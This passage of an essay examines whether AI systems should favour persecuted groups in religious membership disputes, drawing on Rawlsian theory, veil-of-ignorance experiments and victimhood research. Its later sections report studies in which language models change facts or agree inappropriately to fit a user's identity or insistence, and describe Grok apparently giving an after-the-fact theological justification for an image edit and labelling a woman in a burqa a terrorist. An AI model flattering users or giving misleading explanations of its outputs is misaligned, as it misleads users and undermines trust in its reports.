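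Rawls also identified the least advantaged by their share of primary goods, the things people need whatever their aims, such as income and opportunities. The persecuted aren't always the worst off by that measure, or by Parfit's.

A more basic problem is that the difference principle is for choosing among arrangements that already respect the basic liberties. A state that jails people for describing their own faith violates the first principle. Under Rawls's theory it must stop, and favourable treatment elsewhere would not justify continuing. Rawls left the question of what people are owed when a society violates the basic liberties to non-ideal theory, much of which he did not develop. Someone could build a case for the rule there, but they would have to supply most of the premises.

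The difference principle becomes relevant when an institution uses a label to distribute money or posts. If a public scholarship fund for Muslims used an AI system to check eligibility, Rawls's theory would apply to the fund as a whole. The first question would be why a public fund had a religious test, and dropping the test might be better than adjusting the label.

### The social bases of self-respect

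Self-respect, which Rawls thought was perhaps the most important primary good, is closer to what a label can affect. A person with self-respect believes that her aims are worth pursuing and that she can pursue them. Institutions can't distribute a feeling, so Rawls's principles cover its social bases, meaning the public conditions that support it. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the difference principle may extend to any system that affects people's social standing and sense of self-worth. He adds that paying people afterwards can't make up for every such inequality, so designers should try to prevent them.

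The best Rawlsian argument for taking a side rests on self-respect. Pakistani law already makes it a crime for Ahmadis to call themselves Muslims, and a widely used AI system that repeats the state's classification further undermines their self-respect. A Sunni whom the system contradicts still has the support of the law, the schools and nearly all the mosques. Being contradicted therefore does more damage to an Ahmadi, so classifying Ahmadis as Muslims benefits the person whose self-respect has less support. Unlike the appeal to income, this argument explains why persecution should matter to the classification at all.

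However, Rawls tied self-respect mainly to equal citizenship and to belonging to some association whose members value what one does. He didn't require everyone else to accept a person's description of herself. A Catholic can deny that Latter-day Saints are Christians and still defend their right to worship, vote and hold office. Ahmadis have a close community that affirms their faith, but in Pakistan they lack equal citizenship, which a chatbot can't give them.

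Like the prioritarian argument, this one depends on how much a label hurts each side, which a persecution score doesn't measure. In the Messianic dispute, either answer could damage someone's self-respect.

### Equal liberty of conscience

Rawls's argument for religious freedom relies more directly on the veil. The parties know that they may have religious convictions, but not what those convictions are or whether most people share them. If they allowed the dominant faith to suppress the others, each would risk belonging to a suppressed one. Rawls thought that anyone who took that gamble would show that he didn't take his convictions seriously. The parties therefore secure the same liberty for every faith.

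Suppose they also have to decide how AI systems classify contested groups. Any of them could be on either side of a dispute, and could be persecuted or safe. Liberty of conscience protects both an Ahmadi's freedom to call himself a Muslim and a Sunni's freedom to believe that the Ahmadi isn't one. Freedom of association lets a church decide whom it admits. People who wanted to protect their convictions, whatever they turned out to be, would have good reason to prefer an attributed answer, which leaves everyone free to live by their own.

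The rule would let an AI system contradict a British Sunni about his own religion because of what other people have done to Ahmadis, mostly in another country. He could reasonably say that his conscience counted for less than an Ahmadi's. Liberty of conscience therefore supports equal treatment more directly than it supports a preference for one side.

Equal treatment can still mean seeking out the Ahmadi sources that Pakistani law suppresses. This helps the persecuted party, but only by giving it the hearing the other side already has.

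A forced choice is harder, because one side must lose. The Rawlsian case for the rule is strongest here, because the parties might want to protect themselves against the worst combination, which is to be persecuted and also have the system reject their account of their faith. But this reasoning is persuasive only if the wrong label makes a persecuted person's life much worse, as the third condition for maximin requires. If the label has little effect, the parties could just as well choose self-description for everyone.

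If the label has a large effect, the parties would protect themselves against the harm itself. Being recorded as a Muslim can endanger an Ahmadi in Pakistan, so the parties would do better with a rule against assigning any label that exposes a person to serious danger. Developers could apply this rule without deciding which of the two groups has suffered more.

### Public reason

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls started from the fact that reasonable people in a free society will keep disagreeing about religion. He concluded that citizens and officials who settle fundamental political questions should rely on public reasons, which others can accept without sharing their faith. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes Rawls's earlier statement of this idea, that a public conception of justice should be, as far as possible, independent of "controversial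 philosophical and ...".

The Ahmadi dispute is mainly about prophethood, so an official who says whether Ahmadis are Muslims is ruling on a doctrine of this kind.

Supporters of the rule can point out that it relies on persecution, which Sunnis, Ahmadis and atheists can all recognise as an evil, and makes no claim about prophets. But the rule's output, which is what the user receives, is a statement about who is a Muslim. The persecution of Ahmadis gives a Sunni good reason to want them protected, but not to think that they have read the Quran correctly.

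A developer could avoid the problem by changing what the system asserts, for example by labelling a data column "religion, as the person describes it" instead of ruling on anyone's doctrine. But the same label works for both persecuted and unpersecuted groups, so a developer who adopts it no longer needs to favour the more persecuted party.

Rawls meant public reason to govern the use of political power, so it applies to judges, legislators and candidates for office, and to citizens when they vote on fundamental matters. Churches, universities and newspapers may argue from any doctrine they like. Public reason therefore counts against a chatbot ruling on doctrine only to the extent that the chatbot resembles a public institution.

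### Whether a chatbot's default belongs to the basic structure

The principles of distributive justice apply to what Rawls called the basic structure. This is the way a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economy, fit together to assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, has argued in two works that these principles partly apply to AI.

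In the 2020 paper, Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose principles for AI, rather than trying to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory, he argues, couldn't convince everyone else, and using it anyway would impose some people's values on others. One of the fair methods he considers is a veil that hides people's belief systems as well as their social position. He expects people behind the veil to want AI that is safe, and probably under human control. More tentatively, he thinks they would be drawn to egalitarian or prioritarian principles, a strong version of which would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people. But he also expects them to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, so a principle for a welfare agency's software doesn't automatically apply to a personal assistant.

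In his 2022 essay, Gabriel argues that the basic structure consists of people and technology working together, and that AI now shapes parts of it, such as parole, welfare and credit. He takes two tests from Rawls. A practice falls under distributive justice if it helps to maintain background justice, which means preventing the combined effect of many individual choices from destroying people's equal standing. It also falls under distributive justice if it has a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's life chances. He thinks systems that decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment meet both tests. Search and curation systems probably have profound effects, since they influence what people believe, but he is less sure that they affect background justice. He calls attempts to extend the principles this far "somewhat inconclusive".

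A chatbot's answer about Ahmadis is one of these uncertain cases. It can influence opinion, but it doesn't imprison anyone or distribute anything. The closest comparison may be the media, which Rawls left outside the basic structure, though he insisted that they remain compatible with just institutions. The same label is clearly inside the basic structure when it appears in a state's identity-card system or in a model that a government uses to screen asylum claims.

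A Rawlsian defence of the rule is awkward whether or not the AI system belongs to the basic structure. If it does, the difference principle applies, but so does public reason, under which the state should not settle doctrine. If it doesn't, the company behind it is freer to take a theological side, but the difference principle no longer gives it a reason to side with the worse-off party. Gabriel also thinks the demand for public justification may extend beyond the basic structure. If so, chatbot developers could owe the public an explanation of their defaults even where the difference principle doesn't apply to them.

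### Harsanyi's reply and Buchak's middle position

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. He supposed that each person has an equal chance of being anyone in the society and maximises expected utility. On these assumptions, the best society is the one with the highest average utility, however badly off its poorest members are. Deriving any priority for the worst off from the veil of ignorance therefore requires a further assumption about risk.

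Buchak defends a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. She keeps Harsanyi's probabilities but argues that a rational person may care more about bad outcomes than good ones. Let r(p) be the weight a person gives to a benefit that she has probability p of receiving. Harsanyi's chooser has r(p) = p. A more cautious chooser might have r(p) = p², which gives an 80% chance of a benefit a weight of 0.64. Maximin gives no weight to benefits that are less than certain.

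Suppose a claimant group makes up 5% of a society. Excluding it leaves its members at level 5 and everyone else at 40. Including it raises its members to 10 and lowers everyone else's level by either 0.4 or 1.

| Method | Exclude | Include, others lose 0.4 | Include, others lose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility (Harsanyi) | 38.25 | 38.12 | 37.55 |
| Buchak's method with r(p) = p² | 36.59 | 36.71 | 36.17 |
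| Worst outcome (maximin) | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Harsanyi's method excludes the group in both cases, and maximin includes it in both. Buchak's method includes it when the burden on others is small and excludes it when the burden is larger. She calls her view relative prioritarianism because it gives extra weight to people who are worse off than others. In this respect it fits the rule better than Parfit's view, which bases priority on people's absolute levels of well-being.

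But the extra weight can be modest. With r(p) = p², each member of a very small worst-off group counts about twice as much as anyone else. If the label affected everyone in Pakistan, where Sunnis outnumber Ahmadis 400 to 1, the average Ahmadi's loss would still have to be about 200 times the average Sunni's to outweigh the Sunnis' combined loss. A more cautious r would lower that figure. Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A developer who sets a default for strangers is choosing for such people.

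Jacob Nebel replied in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that Buchak's method goes wrong when a policy's results are themselves uncertain, because it can recommend a policy that is guaranteed to produce a worse distribution. In a made-up case with two people and a coin toss, policy A gives them 0 and 10 after heads, and 20 each after tails. Policy B gives them 3 each after heads and 21 each after tails. With r(p) = p², B has the better distribution either way, by 3 to 2.5 after heads and by 21 to 20 after tails. Yet a person behind the veil, who doesn't know who she will be or how the coin will land, values A at 8.125 and B at 7.5, so she chooses A.

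Someone could avoid this problem by scoring each distribution first and then averaging over the coin toss. But a cautious person behind the veil would not judge her own prospects that way, and the argument for the view is based on how she would judge them. The problem matters for AI defaults because nobody knows in advance what effects a label will have.

### What people choose behind the veil

Two political scientists, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, tested what real people would choose. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the pair's experiment with 34 groups of five students. Each group had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before its members learned their own income class, and the choice affected what they were paid. Twenty-three groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum,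 and two chose to maximise the average with a limit on inequality. Only one group chose to maximise the lowest income, as Rawls would have predicted, and only one chose to maximise the average alone. The other seven couldn't agree.

The nearest equivalent for AI labels would be to guarantee that no default puts anyone in serious danger, and then choose the label on other grounds, such as accuracy. This policy would protect persecuted groups without settling any dispute in their favour.

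In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) reported an early test of the veil for AI. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, although participants in four of the studies thought the bots were people. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards.

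Weidinger and colleagues report that most people behind the veil chose to help the worst off. In the first four studies, the odds of making that choice were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high behind the veil. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) describes a chart that puts the share behind the veil at almost 75%. For people who knew their field, it gives two inconsistent figures, about half that share and almost 25%.

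The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", though participants still saw bar charts of the results. The veil had no significant effect in this study, which suggests that part of the effect depended on reading the words "most disadvantaged". Gabriel and McKee nevertheless say that the pattern appeared in all five versions.

After the harvest, participants learned that they would have a new field in a hypothetical further round, and chose again. For some, the first choice had helped them but would now work against them. Within this group in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off made that choice again, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%. The veil made no significant difference to how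 often people repeated their choice in the fourth study, where participants knew that the others were bots, or in the fifth.

Fairness seemed to matter more than fear of getting a bad field. In the first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for about 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision made for other reasons.

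None of this shows that people would want an AI system to favour a persecuted group in a religious dispute. Everyone in the game could see who was disadvantaged, extra trees are clearly a benefit, and providing them did not require contradicting anyone's beliefs. The veil hid which field a participant had, but she still knew her religion. Helping the worst off also meant sacrificing some of the total harvest, whereas the rule applies only when the reasons are almost balanced. Participants could not choose to set a floor, which was the most popular option in the earlier experiment, or give any equivalent of an attributed answer. A better test would ask people to choose a classification policy before they learned which side of a dispute they were on.

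All participants in the first study lived in the United Kingdom, and the later studies used the same recruitment criteria. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel call the work a proof of concept and say that principles for AI also need democratic legitimacy. There seems to be no published replication with human participants, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

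Deck and colleagues repeated the older income experiment with AI agents in place of students. In the main version, 29 of 33 groups chose to maximise average income with a floor under the lowest income, but the results changed with the setup. When the agents ran on Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 on American ones. When the researchers wrote the agents' personas in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. Neuman suggests that a language model might approximate the original position because it draws on many human identities without having one of its own. A developer who relied on that idea to choose a default could get a different principle from a different model.

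## Whether the rule rewards claims of victimhood

The moral arguments for the rule depend on the facts about persecution being settled. But once people know that the default favours the more persecuted party, both parties to a dispute gain by claiming persecution. They can invent incidents, exaggerate real ones or stretch the word "persecution" to cover ordinary criticism. If enough of them do, the default will favour whichever party complains most effectively.

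### When an unfounded claim pays

A simple model shows when this would be worth a party's while. All its numbers are illustrative. Let t be the chance that the dispute is tied, q the chance that someone exposes the claim, b the gain from winning the default, c the cost of claiming and f the penalty for exposure. Assume that an unexposed claim always wins a tied dispute. An unfounded claim then pays when

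t(1 − q)b > c + qf.

With b = 100, q = 0.5, c = 2 and f = 10, the right-hand side is 7. If persecution decided every dispute, t would be 1 and the left-hand side would be 50, so making the claim would benefit the claimant. If the dispute has only a one-in-ten chance of being tied (t = 0.1), the left-hand side falls to 5 and making the claim no longer benefits them. The two sides are equal at t = 0.14.

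Confining the rule to ties therefore weakens the incentive, but less than it first appears. The incentive depends on the party's estimate of t for its own dispute, and a party that has seen the developer call that dispute a tie knows that t is 1. Outsiders can't check a developer's findings unless the developer publishes them, but publishing them restores the full incentive in the disputes where the rule applies. Any chance of exposure above 40% deters the false claim when t = 0.1, but it takes a chance of about 89% when t = 1.

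The rule can also lead both parties to exaggerate, even though both would do better if neither did. Suppose they are equally persecuted, nobody checks their claims, and a coin toss settles the default if their claims match. Winning the default is worth 100 points, and exaggerating subtracts 2. If neither party exaggerates, each expects 50 points. If only one does, it gets 98 and the other gets nothing. If both do, the coin toss decides and each expects 48. Each party therefore does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does.

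The model probably overstates b. Religious bodies already have strong reasons to publicise persecution, since publicity can bring donations, asylum for their members and diplomatic support. A chatbot's wording adds little to these incentives, though a state register or scholarship fund that used the rule would add much more.

### What experiments show about individuals

*Signaling Virtuous Victimhood as Indicators of Dark Triad Personalities* (Ok et al., 2020) tested whether claims of victimhood bring rewards and what sort of person makes them often.

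Claiming victimhood seems to bring rewards. In one experiment, 377 people read a crowdfunding appeal from a young woman who needed $6,000 for college. Their average willingness to donate, on a seven-point scale, was 2.45 for the basic appeal and 3.97 for a version that added an abusive relationship and other hardships. In another experiment, 235 people read about a man whom a stranger had shot and paralysed, and said how much of a spare $100 they would give him. They offered about $23 if the shooting happened outside a grocery store and about $9 if it happened at a strip club he often visited. The injury was the same in both versions, so a developer who relied on sympathy would favour groups that make a good impression.

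Ok and colleagues measured victim signalling by asking 594 people how often they told others about their disadvantages, such as not being accepted by society because of their identity. The answers correlated with the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) at 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation between people. The correlation held after controls for characteristics such as ethnicity, disability and income. In a separate coin-flip game with a cash bonus, 22 of 296 players lied about the result. The liars averaged 3.02 on the five-point victim-signalling scale, compared with 1.94 for the other players.

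The last study came closest to measuring the behaviour that worries critics of the rule. It asked 278 people to imagine competing for a job with another intern who was friendly to their face but seemed disrespectful, and then to report on the rival's conduct. People who more often presented themselves as both victims and virtuous made more accusations that the story didn't support, but the correlation was only 0.21. Participants made an average of 0.58 out of four possible unsupported accusations.

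That study also roughly tested the incentive itself. Ok and colleagues told some participants that the company readily believed complaints of discrimination and told others that it was more sceptical. This made no difference to any outcome. If the objection were right, participants would have made more accusations when the company was readier to believe them, so the result is evidence against it. The evidence is weak, though, because the scenario was imaginary and everyone already had a reason to accuse the rival.

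None of this shows that people who often claim victimhood are lying. The scale counts claims without checking them, so an Ahmadi who often and truthfully tells people that Pakistan has violated her rights would score high. Ok and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish whether the claims were accurate. But they report that 34% of 300 American adults and 24% of 1,509 Canadians admitted that they had at some point pretended to be hurt or harmed to get something they wanted.

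*Virtuous victimhood as a dark triad resource transfer strategy* (Bates, Grant and colleagues, 2025) followed up this work with 750 people in Britain. According to PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to virtuous victim signaling and exploitation of accusations*, the study again linked virtuous victim signalling to narcissism and Machiavellianism, even after controlling for demographics and signs of actual victimisation such as health problems. The link now looks fairly reliable in English-speaking countries, but health problems are a poor proxy for religious persecution.

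Sincere people can also overclaim. *The Tendency for Interpersonal Victimhood* (Gabay, Hameiri and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies that developed and examined a measure of an enduring feeling of being a victim across different kinds of relationships. Its components include a need for recognition and a belief in one's own moral superiority. Someone with this trait may believe every complaint he makes, so the threat of exposure won't deter him. The incentive model describes calculated lying, so it doesn't help explain his behaviour.

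### From individuals to religious bodies

A church or a council of scholars has no personality score. Its public claims pass through leaders, lawyers and press officers, who have a long-term reputation to protect but are also better at building a case than an aggrieved intern. The correlations among individuals are therefore very weak evidence of how often religious bodies make false claims. The donation experiments apply more readily here, because the developers and officials who hear a religious body's claims are individuals too.

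*When Suffering Begets Suffering*, by Noor, Shnabel and colleagues, defines competitive victimhood as the efforts of groups in violent conflict to establish that they have suffered more than their adversaries. It traces these efforts to groups' general tendency to compete and to the deep sense of victimisation that conflict produces, and argues that this competition helps conflicts escalate and hinders peaceful settlements. Such groups already compete over the comparison that the rule requires, and the rule would reward the winner.

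Powerful groups, as well as weak ones, might want the membership default. In PsyPost's *Study finds the need for power predicts engaging in competitive victimhood*, Nurit Shnabel explains that groups struggle over power, such as budgets and influence, and over which of them is morally good. *Replicating What Motivates Conflicting Groups to Engage in Competitive Victimhood*, by Halabi, Noor and Dovidio, examines the same two needs. *Powerful victims*, by Bloy, Halperin and colleagues, compared a high-power group with a low-power one and found that competitive victimhood changes with the circumstances. A membership default offers some influence and some moral standing, so the excluding group has reason to compete for it even where it controls the state. Pakistan's telecom regulator already treats it as sacrilege for an Ahmadi to call himself a Muslim. Under the rule, an excluding group could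 present that offence to its beliefs as persecution.

This research is also limited because it mostly concerns what members of a group believe about its suffering, and leaders may claim more or less than that. A group that is eager to be seen as the greater victim may also be right. Jews and Ahmadis, for example, might insist on their suffering because they have suffered.

### Campbell and Manning's victimhood culture

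The sociologists Bradley Campbell and Jason Manning make a broader argument about the rewards of victim status, which distinguishes three moral cultures. In an honour culture, such as that of the old American South, people answer insults with violence to protect a reputation for toughness. In a dignity culture, they ignore slights and go to the authorities only over serious wrongs. Campbell and Manning think the third, victimhood culture, is spreading from American campuses. Reason's *Victimhood Culture in America* quotes a definition of it in which people are quick to feel slighted, complain to third parties and try to be seen as victims in need of help.

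On this account, a developer who applied the rule would be another third party to complain to. Why Evolution Is True's *A new book and a video on victimhood culture* (2018) notes that the pair's book covers claims from both the political left and right, though it concentrates on campuses. The post adds that Christians and conservatives often portray themselves as beleaguered.

The philosopher Regina Rini (2015) argues in *Microaggression, macro harm* that Campbell and Manning's history describes only the moral culture of the most powerful groups. An enslaved man in the old South could not challenge his owner to a duel, however badly he was insulted. If people like him never had access to honour or dignity as Campbell and Manning describe them, their descendants may be complaining because someone will finally listen, not because people have become more sensitive.

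In a reply to critics on the website The Righteous Mind, Campbell and Manning grant that people in nearly every society have complained to third parties. They maintain that today's students do so more readily than students did 50 or 60 years ago, and they call this an empirical matter. They are right that it is empirical, but settling it would take evidence on how often people complained in each period. Even a proven increase wouldn't show that any particular complaint was false.

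The thesis also applies poorly in much of the world, where older values of toughness and stoicism still prevail, as Econlib's *We Have Never Been Woke Part 7 Victimhood Culture* points out. The authorities an Ahmadi in Punjab would appeal to also enforce the law against him.

### When complaint is dangerous

A persecuted group may complain too little, although critics of the rule worry about the opposite. An Ahmadi who tells the Pakistani police that a mob attacked him for being a Muslim commits an offence under Section 298-C by describing himself as a Muslim, and his complaint may provoke another attack.

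The model can include the danger of reporting real persecution. Nobody can expose a true claim as false, so q is zero and the claim is worth making when tb > c. With b = 100 and t = 0.1, tb is 10. If c is 2 for a group in London and 20 for one in Lahore, the London group complains and the Lahore group stays silent. Confining the rule to ties therefore weakens the incentive both to report real persecution and to invent it. In practice, groups have more pressing reasons than an AI default to report attacks, but the danger of reporting remains.

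Complaints are a more informative signal of persecution when they are easier to make for those who are telling the truth. They are often easiest for groups that live in safety, so a developer who simply counted complaints could rank the parties in the wrong order. Suppose the claimant group reports one incident in five and the excluding group reports four in five. The claimant group would have to suffer more than four times as many incidents per person before the records showed that it was worse off.

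Under-reporting happens in free countries too. In a 2018 survey of Jews in 12 European Union countries, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that 79% of those who had experienced antisemitic harassment in the previous five years had not reported the most serious incident to anyone. The most common reason was that they thought nothing would change. No comparable survey seems to cover both sides of a membership dispute, so nobody knows how far reporting rates differ between, say, Jews and Messianic Jews.

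Signalling victimhood can also damage a person's reputation. PsyPost's *People who signal victimhood are seen as having more manipulative traits* describes a study by Karl Aquino, one of Ok's co-authors, and others. That study, *The reputational consequences of victim signaling* (2025), also found that liberals were less likely than conservatives to judge members of minority groups narcissistic or psychopathic when they signalled victimhood. Two developers with different politics might therefore give the same claim different weight, which is a reason to base the decision on records rather than on developers' own judgement.

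### Independent records and delay

Using independent records instead of a group's own account should raise the chance of exposing a false claim, but records are often less independent than they look. Pakistan's human rights commission relied partly on the Ahmadi community's monthly reports, and a police database contains only incidents that someone dared to report and an officer agreed to write down.

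Laws and court judgments are the most useful records for the rule, because they exist whether or not anyone complains. Anyone can read Section 298-C, for example, without relying on an Ahmadi's account of it. Findings that go against the interests of the body that made them, such as a state commission's criticism of the state, also deserve extra weight. Neither kind of record is much use where persecution is informal, because a group whose neighbours burn its shops may leave less trace in the law than a group that only lacks a tax exemption.

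Records don't stop a party from stretching the definition of persecution. Open Doors counts hostile attitudes and words as persecution of Christians, so a church that adopted its definition could truthfully report a great deal of persecution in a peaceful country. To prevent this, developers would have to choose a narrower definition, such as violence, imprisonment and legal penalties, before looking at any particular dispute, and apply it to both parties.

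A second safeguard is to use only data that are several years old, which gives journalists and courts time to find out what happened. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that someone exposes a false claim. The chance of exposure within three years is then about 66%. In a dispute that everyone knows is tied, the chance must be 89% to deter a false claim under the model, so the delay would have to be seven years. An attack on a group in 2026 would then not affect the classification until 2033, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

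Developers could instead apply the delay only to claims that are hard to verify. A new law banning a group's worship could count at once, while disputed reports of harassment could wait. Heavier penalties for false claims would help in theory, but a developer's only real penalty is to disregard a group's future claims. That would punish ordinary members, including persecuted ones, for what their leaders said.

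### What users say about themselves

In the middle of a conversation, a user can claim to be persecuted. Typing the sentence takes almost no effort, nobody is likely to check it, and there is no penalty. In the model, c, q and f are all close to zero, so a user benefits from making the claim whenever it might change the answer. The remedy is to set the default in advance and keep it fixed whatever users say about their suffering, so that the claim cannot change the answer.

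Language models don't naturally behave like this. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) compared the answers Llama3 and Qwen3 gave to users of different identities in five applications, including medical advice and politicised factual questions. Both models changed their answers in all five, and were particularly sensitive to a user's age, religion, region of birth and region of residence. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) asked models "Is the U.S.-Mexico border secure?" on behalf of different users. Some answers began with facts about enforcement, and the users who got these were 39 on average. Others began with geography, and the users who got those were 21 on average.

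Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a doubtful claim, each suited to a particular invented user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user changed little, so the effect seems to depend on the fit between the person and the claim.

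Insistence also seems to make models more likely to agree. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. A user who says that denying her faith is itself an act of persecution seems closed to disagreement.

Well-meaning developers may make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with an AI judge that rewarded certain values. The model agreed inappropriately about 6 percentage points more often when the judge rewarded supportiveness than when it rewarded the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to produce such an effect, so the result isn't typical of training in general. But a developer who wants a system to be kind to vulnerable people could easily choose to reward supportiveness.

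These results don't directly show what would happen to a membership default. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users, and their grading scheme puts faith-based claims in a separate category because they can't be checked against a factual answer. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) is closer to the subject and looks at users who say they are changing religion. Gemini 3.1 Pro called a Buddhist's move to agnosticism "a natural evolution", and Llama 4 Maverick suggested that a Jehovah's Witness drawn to the Latter-day Saints might read the Book of Mormon. A stated identity does not always bring friendlier treatment, however. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that several models scored lower on emotional understanding when the user's profile was Muslim, although the direction of bias varied between models and tasks.

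Some developers will want answers to follow the user's religion. In *LUCid* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, a judge marks an answer as a match if it suits the likely norms and values of the user's religion. That makes sense for recipes, but on "Are Ahmadis Muslims?" it could reward a system for telling Sunnis no and Ahmadis yes. A system that gave everyone the same default answer would then appear to fail.

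The fixed default applies only when nobody has specified a standpoint, so an Ahmadi who asks for an essay written from within her own faith should get one that calls her a Muslim. A user who says she is in danger should also get different safety advice, perhaps a warning against posting the essay under her name, but her danger isn't evidence about who is a Muslim.

Developers can check whether a default holds by varying what users say about themselves. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) uses prompts that are identical except for the user's religion, which is Christian, Muslim, Hindu or Jewish. Membership disputes would need finer categories, since putting both Ahmadis and Sunnis under "Muslim" assumes an answer to whether Ahmadis are Muslims. A developer could ask that question as an Ahmadi, a Sunni and an atheist, then repeat each prompt with a sentence claiming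 persecution. No test of this kind seems to have been published, though it would be inexpensive to run.

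## Whether outsiders are deciding theology

A default that stayed the same for every user would still answer a religious question, and most of the people who set it would not belong to the religion. Critics can object that a software company lacks the competence to say who is a true Muslim or Christian because it doesn't know enough about prophethood or the Trinity. They can also object that it lacks standing, the right to give an answer that others should accept. For example, an atheist professor who knows more canon law than a bishop still can't annul a marriage.

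A company can hire scholars for their expertise, though it must choose whose scholars to hire, and it will find it harder to gain the standing to decide religious questions. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, uses the phrase "algorithmic religious authority" for the legitimacy people grant to software that gives religious guidance. In traditional Islamic scholarship, he writes, authority rests on chains of transmission, legal method and consensus, and anyone who issues a ruling answers for it to the community and to God. Developers, data curators and institutions share that responsibility for a chatbot's ruling, and a user who thinks the ruling is wrong may have nowhere to appeal. Muslim jurists also treat disagreement as normal, whereas chatbots tend to reduce it to one fluent answer.

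### Persecution as evidence about doctrine

The rule also seems to decide a theological question for an irrelevant reason. Suppose there is a fact about whether Ahmadis are Muslims. Persecution is evidence about that fact only if it is more likely under one answer than the other. Mobs attack Ahmadis because Ahmadis call themselves Muslims and most clerics disagree. The mobs would have the same motive whether or not the clerics were right, so the persecution is about equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1). A case that scored 0.42 before anyone considered the persecution should still score about 0.42 afterwards.

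Some believers would dispute this. In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus blesses people who are persecuted for righteousness, and Christians have at times taken persecution as a mark of the true church. But a developer who relied on that idea to classify a group would be making a theological judgment.

The objection that outsiders are deciding theology does not apply if the system uses the rule only to choose an output when the reasons about membership don't settle the question, and makes this clear to users.

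### Grok and the "fake gods"

On 1 October 2026, a user of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to remove the "fake gods" from a picture. The Catholic Herald's *Grok AI affirms the divinity of Christ* (2026) reports that the picture showed Jesus with Thor, Egyptian and Aztec deities, Satan and the founders of other religions, and had drawn 14 million views. Grok's edited version showed Jesus alone.

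When a user asked why, Grok answered that Jesus is a historical figure strongly attested by contemporary sources, unlike the "purely mythological" figures around him. But evidence that someone lived doesn't show that he was divine, and the picture also appeared to include Muhammad and Confucius, who were historical people too. The Western Journal's *Look* (2026), which welcomed the result, concedes that neither man claimed to be a god.

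The explanation may have had nothing to do with the edit. Townhall's *AI Model ‘Affirms’ the Gospel and Doubles Down* (2026), also a friendly account, mentions users who said that Grok kept whichever god stood in the centre of the image. If they are right, the software probably preserved the main subject of the picture and produced the theological explanation later, when people asked for a reason. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically. But Grok's image editing had already applied another loaded label based on appearance. *Grok's 'Terrorist' Test* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a picture of two women, each carrying a child and a gun. When told to "remove the terrorist", Grok erased the woman in a burqa.

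Grok's edit was about which gods are real, not who belongs to a religion, so it is a cruder case than a membership default. In both cases, though, an ordinary request contains a forced choice, and Grok could have avoided it by asking which figures the user meant. According to RELEVANT's *Sam Altman Is ‘Very Uncomfortable’ With People Treating AI Like a Religion* (2026), Grok's later replies affirmed that Jesus is the Son of God. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Chatbot Stated Jesus Did Not Qualify as a Fake God* (2026) adds that the chatbot also said it had no personal faith. Several Christian outlets still presented the replies as an affirmation of Christianity, so a disclaimer may do little once an answer has spread. Two days after the exchange, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was uncomfortable with people ascribing "religious force" to AI models, though he didn't mention Grok.

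### How American courts avoid doctrine

Judges can't stay out of every religious dispute, because some are about who owns church property. In *Presbyterian Church v. Hull Church* (1969), two congregations in Savannah, Georgia, had left their national denomination over the ordination of women and other changes, and wanted to keep their property. Georgia law favoured them if the denomination had departed substantially from its original doctrines, and a jury found that it had. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment. Georgia's test required a civil court to interpret the doctrines and decide how important each was to the religion, and the First Amendment forbids both.

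This is a problem for the rule because detecting a tie requires a theological judgment, even though comparing persecution does not. In the earlier worked example, the weight given to the creed decided whether Latter-day Saints counted as Christians, tied or fell short. By setting that weight, the developer decides how important a doctrine is to Christianity, which the Court said judges may not do, before the tie-breaker applies.

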